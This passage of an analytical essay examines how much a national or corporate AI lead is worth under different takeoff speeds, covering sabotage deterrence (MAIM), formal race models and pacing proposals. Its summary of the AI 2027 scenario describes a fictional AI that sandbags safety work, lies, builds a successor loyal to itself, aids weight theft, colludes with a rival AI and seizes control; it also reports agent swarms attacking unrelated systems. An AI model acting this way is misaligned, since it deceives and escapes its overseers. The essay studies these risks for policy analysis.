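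A single company would find it harder still. Davidson imagined one with $1 trillion of factories and robots and nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. To overtake the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world in that time, the company would have to double its own every month. He later found this more plausible than he had at first, because the company would by then have AI well beyond human level to design the robots, but he would still bet against it.

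Outgrowing the world might also be temporary. If a leader with 90% of world output reaches the limits of technology first, the others eventually catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space while it is still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

Davidson deliberately set aside whether other countries would use force to stop this. When Sam Winter-Levy raised nuclear deterrence in an exchange that Davidson posted in the comments, Davidson agreed that he had overlooked it, but replied that such a rich country would probably develop the technology to disarm its rivals eventually. Kokotajlo's claim that even a small country could outgrow the world also assumed that nobody attacked or blockaded it first.

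## How sabotage and deterrence limit the value of a lead

A country that expects a rival to outgrow or disarm it can attack the rival's AI programme first, by hacking it or destroying its data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that states would do this, and that the threat of attack would stop each of them from using AI to seek dominance.

They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

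### From monopoly to deterrence

If only one state had superintelligence, its AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than any rival could respond, and might even get around nuclear deterrence, though other writers doubt this. Hendrycks and colleagues called this position a strategic monopoly on power. If the state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether or not the state keeps control.

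Promises wouldn't reassure rival states. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

Rivals could also slow the leader down. Building a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The leader could protect its project better, but that would take time and money it needs to stay ahead.

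Each state would therefore expect a bid for dominance to cost it the project and perhaps start a war, so it wouldn't make one.

The possible attacks range from espionage, through covert sabotage that degrades training runs, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres, to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A follower would start with the milder attacks and give the leader a chance to back down. To make escalation less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

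Under MAIM, a state attacks its rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas under MAD it threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

### Why the argument assumes a fast takeoff

If AI progress stayed gradual, countries would have little reason to sabotage each other. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that China was only about six months behind the United States, and that without a sudden jump, it might be that no country would get far enough ahead to dominate.

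Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a state could leap ahead through an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research. The original paper gave the example of a tenfold speed-up, which would make a six-month lead worth five years of progress at the old pace. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article made the same point, and added that both sides would have less incentive to attack if they were confident the capability gap would stay small.

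In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner made much the same assumption about feedback as Hendrycks and colleagues. A lead that grows faster is worth more to the leader, but it also frightens everyone else more. Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States should hurry, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that rivals would sabotage an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence.

### Whether the follower can act in time

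Sabotage protects the follower only if

time to detect the bid + time to decide + time to act < time the leader needs to gain a decisive edge

Hendrycks and colleagues didn't write this condition down, but their argument depends on it. The times in these two cases are invented.

| | Takeoff of two months | Takeoff of three years |
|---|---|---|
| Follower detects the bid | Week 5 | Month 9 |
| Follower's government decides to act | Week 8 | Month 15 |
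| Sabotage takes effect | Week 12 | Month 18 |
| Leader gains a decisive edge | Week 9 | Month 36 |
| Result | Three weeks too late | 18 months to spare |

In the slow case, the follower takes more than six times as long to respond and still has plenty of time. It can try a small cyberattack, see whether the leader backs down, and negotiate before trying anything worse.

In the fast case, the follower can succeed only if it prepares in advance. If it already has access to the leader's networks, and its government has agreed on what would justify an attack, it might need one week to decide and one to act. Sabotage would then take effect in week 7, with two weeks to spare. But the government would have to order an attack within days of the first warning, with little time to check whether it was right.

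The deadline for sabotage could also come before the leader has a decisive edge in anything but defence. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warned that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack altogether. If the leader's AI closed the holes in its own networks in week 6, even the well-prepared follower would be too late for a cyberattack and would have to choose between bombing data centres and giving up.

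On the faster of the two paths worked out earlier, where r is 2, ten doublings of software efficiency take 3.3 months. A follower that needed 12 weeks to strike would do so after nearly five doublings, about two and a half weeks before the leader finished. On the slower path, which Chan and colleagues derived from historical estimates, ten doublings take about 17 and a half months, and the same follower would strike before the first doubling was complete.

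Hendrycks and Khoja maintained that rivals would have plenty of time to respond, because most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence. But that range covers both of these paths, and on the first the follower has almost no margin. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney pointed out that if takeoff is too fast, China may not notice until it is too late, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. Sabotage therefore limits the value of a lead most when takeoff is slow enough for a rival to respond but fast enough to give it a reason to. A lead of a few months is safest from sabotage in a takeoff of a few weeks, when it would also be worth most.

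### Seeing a bid for dominance

The follower can start to respond only when it notices what the leader is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the follower might notice too late, or see a threat that isn't there.

Satellites can find data centres and spies can count chips, but neither method shows how good a rival's algorithms are. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, because the company had used better methods and far less infrastructure than its American rivals. Arnold also noted that AI research takes place in many labs, some spread over several sites, and that spying on them could cause a crisis. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival can't tell whether an operation is meant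 to keep the balance or upset it.

He gave an example of each mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, conclude that China was surging ahead, and attack needlessly. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. If leaders think the second mistake would cost them their independence, they will be tempted to attack on weak evidence. Their rival knows this, and so has a reason to attack first.

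Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but said this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They proposed that states verify where each other's chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, David Abecassis argued that this approach is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expected states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to see. It would instead have to threaten targets that have no clear connection with dangerous AI.

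The reply may show that MAIM isn't responsible for poor visibility, but it doesn't give the follower any more time. The follower most needs to know how much AI is speeding up the leader's research, and no public test measures that, even for labs in the follower's own country.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja proposed drawing a red line at fleets of AIs that design the next generation of AI with no human involvement. Abecassis thought this was about the last point at which a rival could react. A lab might go from acceptable use, such as letting AI write software, to a decisive advantage with very little in between.

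A leader could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. The share of short research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help doubled between March and October 2026. If it keeps rising, a foreign government will struggle to identify the month when research became autonomous, and the leader can point out that people are still involved.

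Hendrycks and Khoja replied that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. A state that misjudges the line will learn of its mistake from the first small act of sabotage.

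That works only if there is time for a second act. In the two-month takeoff, the follower would be lucky to manage one.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier for rivals to see and come well before any takeoff, so the follower would have far longer to respond. But states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and might end up attacking projects that would never have been dangerous.

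### Hidden data centres and repeated delays

RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, raises several objections. One, which Mazarr later restated, is that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Delaney listed the opposing view, that computing power is very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. The two views may concern different aims. Stopping one training run might require damaging only a few sites, while stopping a country's AI research would require damaging most of its large data centres. The second aim becomes more important in a software explosion, because a finished model can do research wherever there are enough chips to run it.

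The leader could also spread its training over many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take enough time and effort to make the leader less competitive, and would confirm to rivals that it was hostile. But if a leader did manage it, the follower would lose its milder options for sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that deterrence would then depend entirely on threats to use missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace only while rivals can see each other's projects clearly and have the means to disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change.

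Even successful sabotage may only cause a delay. If someone corrupts a training run, its developers can go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis had taken part in war games about superintelligence in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly. Both sides slowed down, but he had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop AI development.

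For the value of a lead, though, a delay may be enough:

new lead = old lead − delay to the leader + delay to the follower

If sabotage delays the leader by three months but doesn't delay the follower, a three-month lead disappears and a 24-month lead falls to 21 months. If the leader retaliates and delays the follower by three months too, both leads return to their original length. The leader would therefore want to be able to retaliate in kind even if it couldn't protect its own data centres.

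Stealing the leader's weights also narrows the gap, by speeding the follower up rather than slowing the leader down. It is less provocative than bombing a data centre, and the commenter who defended the paper thought it arguably counted as a maiming attack.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that the prospect of a delay might not deter a state from racing. It would lose about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival wreck it, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to divert resources from research to defence, and would have a reason to avoid the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, if rivals had threatened to sabotage those.

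### The risk of escalation

A cyberattack on a data centre could lead to a much larger war. In 2018, the first Trump administration said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney concluded that the United States could deter Chinese sabotage, because China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Bombing data centres would also violate current norms far more than building them does.

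Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research with near-paranoid intensity and no one can tell when the critical moment has come. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong post, makes a related criticism using game theory. It argues that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and that the uncertainty invites miscalculation.

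Hendrycks and Khoja replied that critics were blaming MAIM for dangers that superintelligence creates anyway. They argued that states will be tempted to attack with or without MAIM, and are less likely to blunder into war if they have discussed in advance what would provoke them. This is a fair defence of explaining the escalation ladder, but a weaker one of their advice to leave data centres vulnerable, which makes an attack easier as well as less violent.

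Mazarr recommends the opposite. He points out that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, not on a constant threat to attack first. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States disperse, conceal and defend its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, to deter conflict without interrupting American progress.

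Mazarr's proposal depends on takeoff being slow. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will. If he is right, the follower can live with a well-defended leader, but in a fast takeoff the follower would fear such a leader and have a reason to attack before its defences were complete.

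Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American AI, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. He counted sabotage only if it delayed American AI by at least six months, so his first two estimates imply a 42% chance of a delay that long, whether or not the United States backed down. A six-month delay would erase most of the American leads that evaluators measured in 2026.

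### Why a longer lead is more dangerous to hold

A follower has good reason to attack if

p × u × s > c

where p is the chance that the lead becomes decisive, u is the chance that the leader would then use it to dominate the follower, s is the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and c is the expected cost of attacking, as a fraction of what the follower would lose if the leader dominated it.

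As an example with invented numbers, suppose sabotage has a 50% chance of working, an attack would be a fifth as bad for the follower as being dominated, and the follower thinks there is a 70% chance that the leader would use a decisive advantage against it. Attacking is then worthwhile if it lowers the follower's risk of being dominated by more than 20 percentage points. If a long lead has an 80% chance of becoming decisive, an attack lowers that risk by 28 points (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8), so the follower attacks. If a short lead has a 30% chance, the reduction is about 11 points, so the follower waits.

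With a short lead, the follower can hope to catch up on its own, the leader has less to gain from racing, and a modest act of sabotage could erase the whole lead. The leader gains more from a long lead, but the follower then has more reason to fear it. Hendrycks and Khoja thought that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's AI.

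A very fast takeoff removes this difference, because even a short lead then has a high chance of becoming decisive. The follower's fear also depends on what it believes about takeoff, whether or not the belief is true. According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* found that the danger of such an attack is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage.

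In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' beliefs about the advantage of reaching human-level AI first affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Mazarr reports that neither government yet expects a sudden, decisive moment. American officials assume that they can stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as inventing it.

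The leader can reduce the danger without giving up its lead if it can convince the follower that it wouldn't abuse a decisive advantage. In the invented example with the long lead, cutting the follower's estimate of u from 70% to 40% lowers the left side to 0.16, and the follower no longer attacks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats this as a signalling game, in which the follower decides whether to fight based on what the leader's actions reveal about its intentions. Credible reassurance is hard if the follower is almost certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it, but it works much better if the follower has doubts, because a little reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack.

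### What the formal models find

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but sabotage is the better choice for each whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds "wonder weapons", pre-emptive strikes and repeated play. Each makes the situation less stable, even though repetition often helps players cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

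*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike becomes worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage if that fails, and I is a fixed cost. If D is 100 and I is 1, an attacker with a 90% chance of success needs a prize of about 12. At 50% it needs 102, and as the chance approaches zero the required prize grows without limit. A secure nuclear arsenal therefore makes waiting safe.

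In the model, whoever comes second in AI is completely dominated and cannot strike back, so the threat of retaliation deters neither side. Both therefore have a reason to move first, even though a failure of control would ruin both. MAIM is an attempt to deter the leader with the threat of sabotage, but the follower has to carry out the sabotage before the leader finishes. The model's result depends on the assumption of complete domination, which is much less plausible if progress is gradual or the follower has nuclear weapons.

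*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying the lead itself, though its model doesn't include sabotage. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause and make it safe. The model varies the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain the technology is. The advantage of winning depends partly on how quickly victory becomes military power, so a faster takeoff would presumably increase that advantage.

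Racing is most tempting when two states are nearly level, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and catastrophe is worth −C. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, and racing guarantees that it finishes first but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is then the better choice unless catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, pausing together is worth 0.65 to each state, and the threshold falls to about 1.3.

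This seems to contradict the idea that a short lead gives the leader less to gain, because Roussel and colleagues assume that a state gains as much from a narrow win as from an easy one. That assumption is reasonable if takeoff is so fast that finishing a week early is decisive. If a narrow win brings only slightly better AI, near-equality is much safer than their model implies.

With a larger gap, the frontrunner would probably win anyway, so racing mostly adds risk, and the frontrunner may pause even if its rival doesn't. The laggard may still race because it has little to lose and a small chance of overtaking a cautious frontrunner. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Each side will pause whatever the other does only when both fear catastrophe enough.

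## Spending months of lead on safety

A leader that fears its own AI may want to slow down regardless of what its rival does, but it can do so only until the rival catches up. A longer lead therefore allows more caution.

Aschenbrenner called this "cashing in" part of a lead. After the six-month delay in his example, a country once two years ahead would still be eighteen months ahead, but one once two months ahead would be four months behind.

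If the follower carries on as before, the cost of slowing down is

lead spent = length of the slowdown × fraction of its pace the leader gives up

A developer that halts for two months loses two months of its lead, as does one that works at half pace for four months. The loss is the same however fast research is moving, but the months may be more useful for safety in a fast takeoff. If AI makes safety research twenty times faster, two months produce as much progress as people alone would make in over three years.

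### A two-month lead in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. In autumn 2027 OpenBrain finds signs that its best AI is working against it. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind at that point. The scenario has two endings, and OpenBrain slows down in only one of them.

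| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best AI | Speed-up of algorithmic research | DeepCent's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | About 6 months |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Not given |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better at coding than any person | 4 times | Not given |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 times | Not given |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 25 times | 2 months |
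| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any person | 50 times | 2 months |

These speed-ups apply only to algorithms. Growth in chips, which supplies about half of AI progress, continues at its usual pace, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress about five times faster.

The speed-ups are also small relative to the size of the AI workforce. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up thirtyfold. Research goes only four times faster, because coding is just one part of it and experiments still take time to run.

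Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated the later stages in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. They guessed how long human researchers with a fixed supply of chips would need to get from one milestone to the next, then worked out how much AI would shorten that time.

| Step | Time with people alone | Speed-up from start to end of step | Time in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 5 months |
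| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1 month |

In the scenario, AIs do more than a century's worth of human research in nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged enormous uncertainty about this. Their 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years of human research, and they wrote that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. Their median forecast put superintelligence in April 2028, a few months later than in the scenario.

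OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it. In July 2027 they release systems almost as good as the coder OpenBrain had in January. They also press for regulations to slow OpenBrain down, but the president is already on OpenBrain's side.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China starts with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Its government merges the country's AI projects around DeepCent and plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. Its spies may get only one chance, so they have to choose between stealing Agent-1 immediately and waiting for a better model. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027, about a month after it appears.

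By August the Chinese lag has fallen from six months to two, partly because of the theft and partly because a spy has passed on the plans for Agent-3 and Agent-4. DeepCent's AI now speeds up research tenfold, as OpenBrain's did two months earlier. But DeepCent has 10% of the world's computing power, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies combined, and its research runs at about half OpenBrain's pace. It has also lost its last spy. AI 2027 predicts that the lag will grow again.

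Multiplying the lag by the leader's recent speed-up gives the capability gap. In mid-2026, six months at 1.5 times the old pace is nine months of algorithmic progress. In August 2027, DeepCent is only two months behind, but OpenBrain's speed-up has risen from 10 to 25 over those two months, averaging about 17, which makes the gap 34 months. The calendar lead falls by two-thirds while the gap in algorithms nearly quadruples. If we include the half of progress that comes from chips, the gap grows from about seven and a half months to about eighteen.

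### Slowing down or racing on

The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. It does better at some safety research when OpenBrain adds random noise to its workings, as though it had been putting some of its ability into doing the work badly. Tools that read its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using it, but stopping could give DeepCent the lead. In October, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on what to do.

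In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts communication between the copies of Agent-4, catches the copies lying and shuts them down. It then trains Safer-1, which reasons in plain English so that people can follow it. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with the 70 that Agent-4 could reach, and DeepCent has caught up by December.

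The slowdown has therefore used up the whole two-month lead in about two months. OpenBrain regains the lead mainly by acquiring other companies' chips. In November, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five largest American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research by a factor of 200, and DeepCent's by a factor of 150. American cyberattacks, a form of the sabotage that MAIM relies on, are also slowing Chinese progress by 40%.

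The United States could recover because it was able to commandeer spare chips from other companies, while China had already pooled nearly all of its own. A leader whose chips were already in one project would have had no comparable reserve, and might have stayed level or fallen behind.

Spending the lead on safety also makes only the leader's AI safer. DeepCent suspects that its own system has the same fault as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it settles for a safety method that is supposed to reduce performance only slightly. The method fails, and the Chinese AI later makes a secret deal with the American one at China's expense.

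In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. By November, DeepCent is three months behind, a month more than before. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders advise the president to refuse because they are winning. The United States never uses its lead for safety, and the AI takes control from both countries.

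AI 2027 doesn't recommend either course. Its slowdown ending is meant to show how people would be most likely to stay in control from that starting point, but its writers said they disagreed with many of the choices in it.

### What the authors have revised

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts of speed more than once. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. About three months later, the group moved its dates earlier, and it did so again in November 2026.

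A faster or slower takeoff changes what a lead is worth, but an earlier or later date doesn't by itself. In an example from August 2026, the group supposed that it would take a year and a half at full speed to get from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. The scenario gets all the way to superintelligence in nine months. If the longer figure is right, a two-month lead covers a smaller part of takeoff, and a leader would have to choose more carefully when to spend it.

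The AI Futures Project has also come to expect a closer race among American companies. In its 2026 scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, while China's DeepCent is more than six months behind. OpenBrain could halt for two months and stay ahead of DeepCent, but both American competitors would overtake it.

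In the new scenario, China again steals the leader's best model, but nobody in America notices because Agent-4 has helped the thieves. When the US government orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, America loses an AI that China still has, and China goes ahead within weeks. A government that thinks it has six months of lead to use on safety may therefore have none, and it would find out only after slowing down.

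Critics have questioned both the pace of *AI 2027* and the ease of its happier ending. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* called it the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise, though a detailed scenario isn't necessarily a likely one. Its authors thought AI might improve up to five times faster or slower in 2027 than they described, and in December 2025 they replaced one of their graphs because they had made a mistake producing it.

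A more basic objection is that a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent such a large speed-up in research. With a fixed supply of chips, a 50-fold speed-up requires an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power of at least 0.85, and a 2,000-fold speed-up requires at least 0.92. Whitfill and Wu's contradictory estimates neither support such values nor rule them out. If the elasticity is only 0.8, DeepCent's two-month lag could amount to at most 32 months of algorithmic progress.

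The slowdown ending also has OpenBrain solve its safety problem very quickly, producing a trustworthy AI by January 2028, three months after the vote. In December 2026, Lifland wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that he and his colleagues didn't think the world was just a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, even with AI helping to do the research. If they are right, a two-month lead is far too short, and so is Aschenbrenner's two-year lead.

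### Amodei's plans for pacing

In 2026, the idea of spending a lead on safety moved from scenarios to company policy. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei endorsed pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

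He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on safety research. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them to understand the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026, he thought models were good enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them. This is an argument for saving a lead until late in AI's development, when researchers can learn more from each month of study.

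Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access employees have, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. He expected coordination among American companies to protect their commercial positions and the national lead, since no company would have to slow down alone.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for legislation that includes a speed limit on AI improving itself. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic would start with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

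Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mostly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei called this very substantial because, he said, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

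Olle Häggström thought the 14-day wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's position to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe thing was to stop. After the November essay, he raised the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposed, optimistically, that AI would need six more generations to reach the critical level, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to only twelve weeks.

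### Why six weeks can become two days

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest takeoff model and found a much larger effect from a rule requiring repeated waits. Waits of 60 days would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and waits of 14 days would postpone it by 37 days, more than twice the length of a single wait.

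Much of the difference probably arises because Anthropic delayed only one training run, while a waiting period applies to every new frontier model.

Each wait costs less than its full length because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. A simple formula shows the effect:

delay from one wait = length of the wait × (1 − research pace with the old model ÷ research pace with the new one)

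A 60-day wait delays research by 30 days if the new model would double its pace, and by 12 days if the model would raise it by only a quarter. Over four successive models that each doubled the pace, 60-day waits would add up to a delay of 120 days, close to Gould and Bostock's 126. Waits of 14 days would add up to 28, somewhat less than their 37, so the formula is only a rough guide to their model.

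By this formula, a single six-week delay sets research back two or three days if the new model would have made research about 6% faster. The effect on when dangerous AI arrives could also be small because only Anthropic delayed its training. If another company was going to reach dangerous capabilities first, the delay wouldn't change the date.

Anthropic's next model may reach customers six weeks later than it would have, which is a real sacrifice in a close commercial race, but the world gains only two to three days to prepare.

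| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Delay to dangerous capabilities from Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days |
| Delay to superintelligence from 14-day waits | 37 days |
| Delay to superintelligence from 60-day waits | 126 days |
| American lead over China, according to the AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months |
| Extra time that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk | 1 to 2 years |
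| Slowdown that Lifland thinks would make the risk very small | Many years |

If China kept its present pace, the 60-day wait would use up all of a four-month lead, or half of an eight-month one. It would still provide only a third of the one-year minimum Amodei wanted. Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals, in their current form, would not provide the extra year or two.

The formula implies that a waiting period causes little delay if takeoff is slow, because new models then hardly speed up research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which appeared a week after the employees' letter, suggests that people who doubt a rapid takeoff could accept such a rule for this reason. It proposes a stricter version than Amodei's, in which companies could use AI for research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

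### Whether slowing down helps China

Many people who oppose pacing fear that it would give the lead to China. Amodei, who shares part of this fear, rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. His company wants the United States to lengthen its lead through tighter chip controls.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that the safety rules people were proposing would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, and compared this with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If a rule slowed American progress by 2%, the US would lose about a week of its lead each year. He added that most people who want to stop AI altogether want China to stop too. His estimate doesn't cover a long American slowdown that China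 refuses to join, which is the case the critics worry about most.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the American lead was about four to eight months, but that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese labs would soon have no new American models or algorithms to copy.

The lead would last a year instead of four to eight months only if Chinese progress fell to between a third and two-thirds of its present pace. That is plausible if copying matters as much as the group believes. But several writers who have studied distillation think Chinese labs could manage without it. If they are right, a halt would end the US lead in much less than a year.

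The one-year estimate also describes conditions in 2026. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent has lost its spies and can no longer steal weights, but it still gains two months on the leader in about two months because its own AI is doing the research. A follower that has automated its research needs the leader's ideas less. So a lead probably lasts longest if the leader uses it before the follower automates its research, though Amodei's argument about what researchers can learn from better models favours waiting.

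The AI Futures Project is also torn over when to slow down. It would most prefer a slowdown late in takeoff, when the danger is greatest and AI can help with safety research. It warns that slowing down early might leave less of the lead for later, but that a government that plans to wait might change its mind or fail to notice when the time comes.

Security can also be a reason to slow down early. American companies can't yet keep out a determined state's spies, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might have it almost as soon as they do. The AI Futures Project suggests that holding capabilities back while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead once such systems exist. Anthropic's decision to use part of its six weeks to protect its weights follows the same reasoning, but six weeks is a short time to secure a company against a foreign government.

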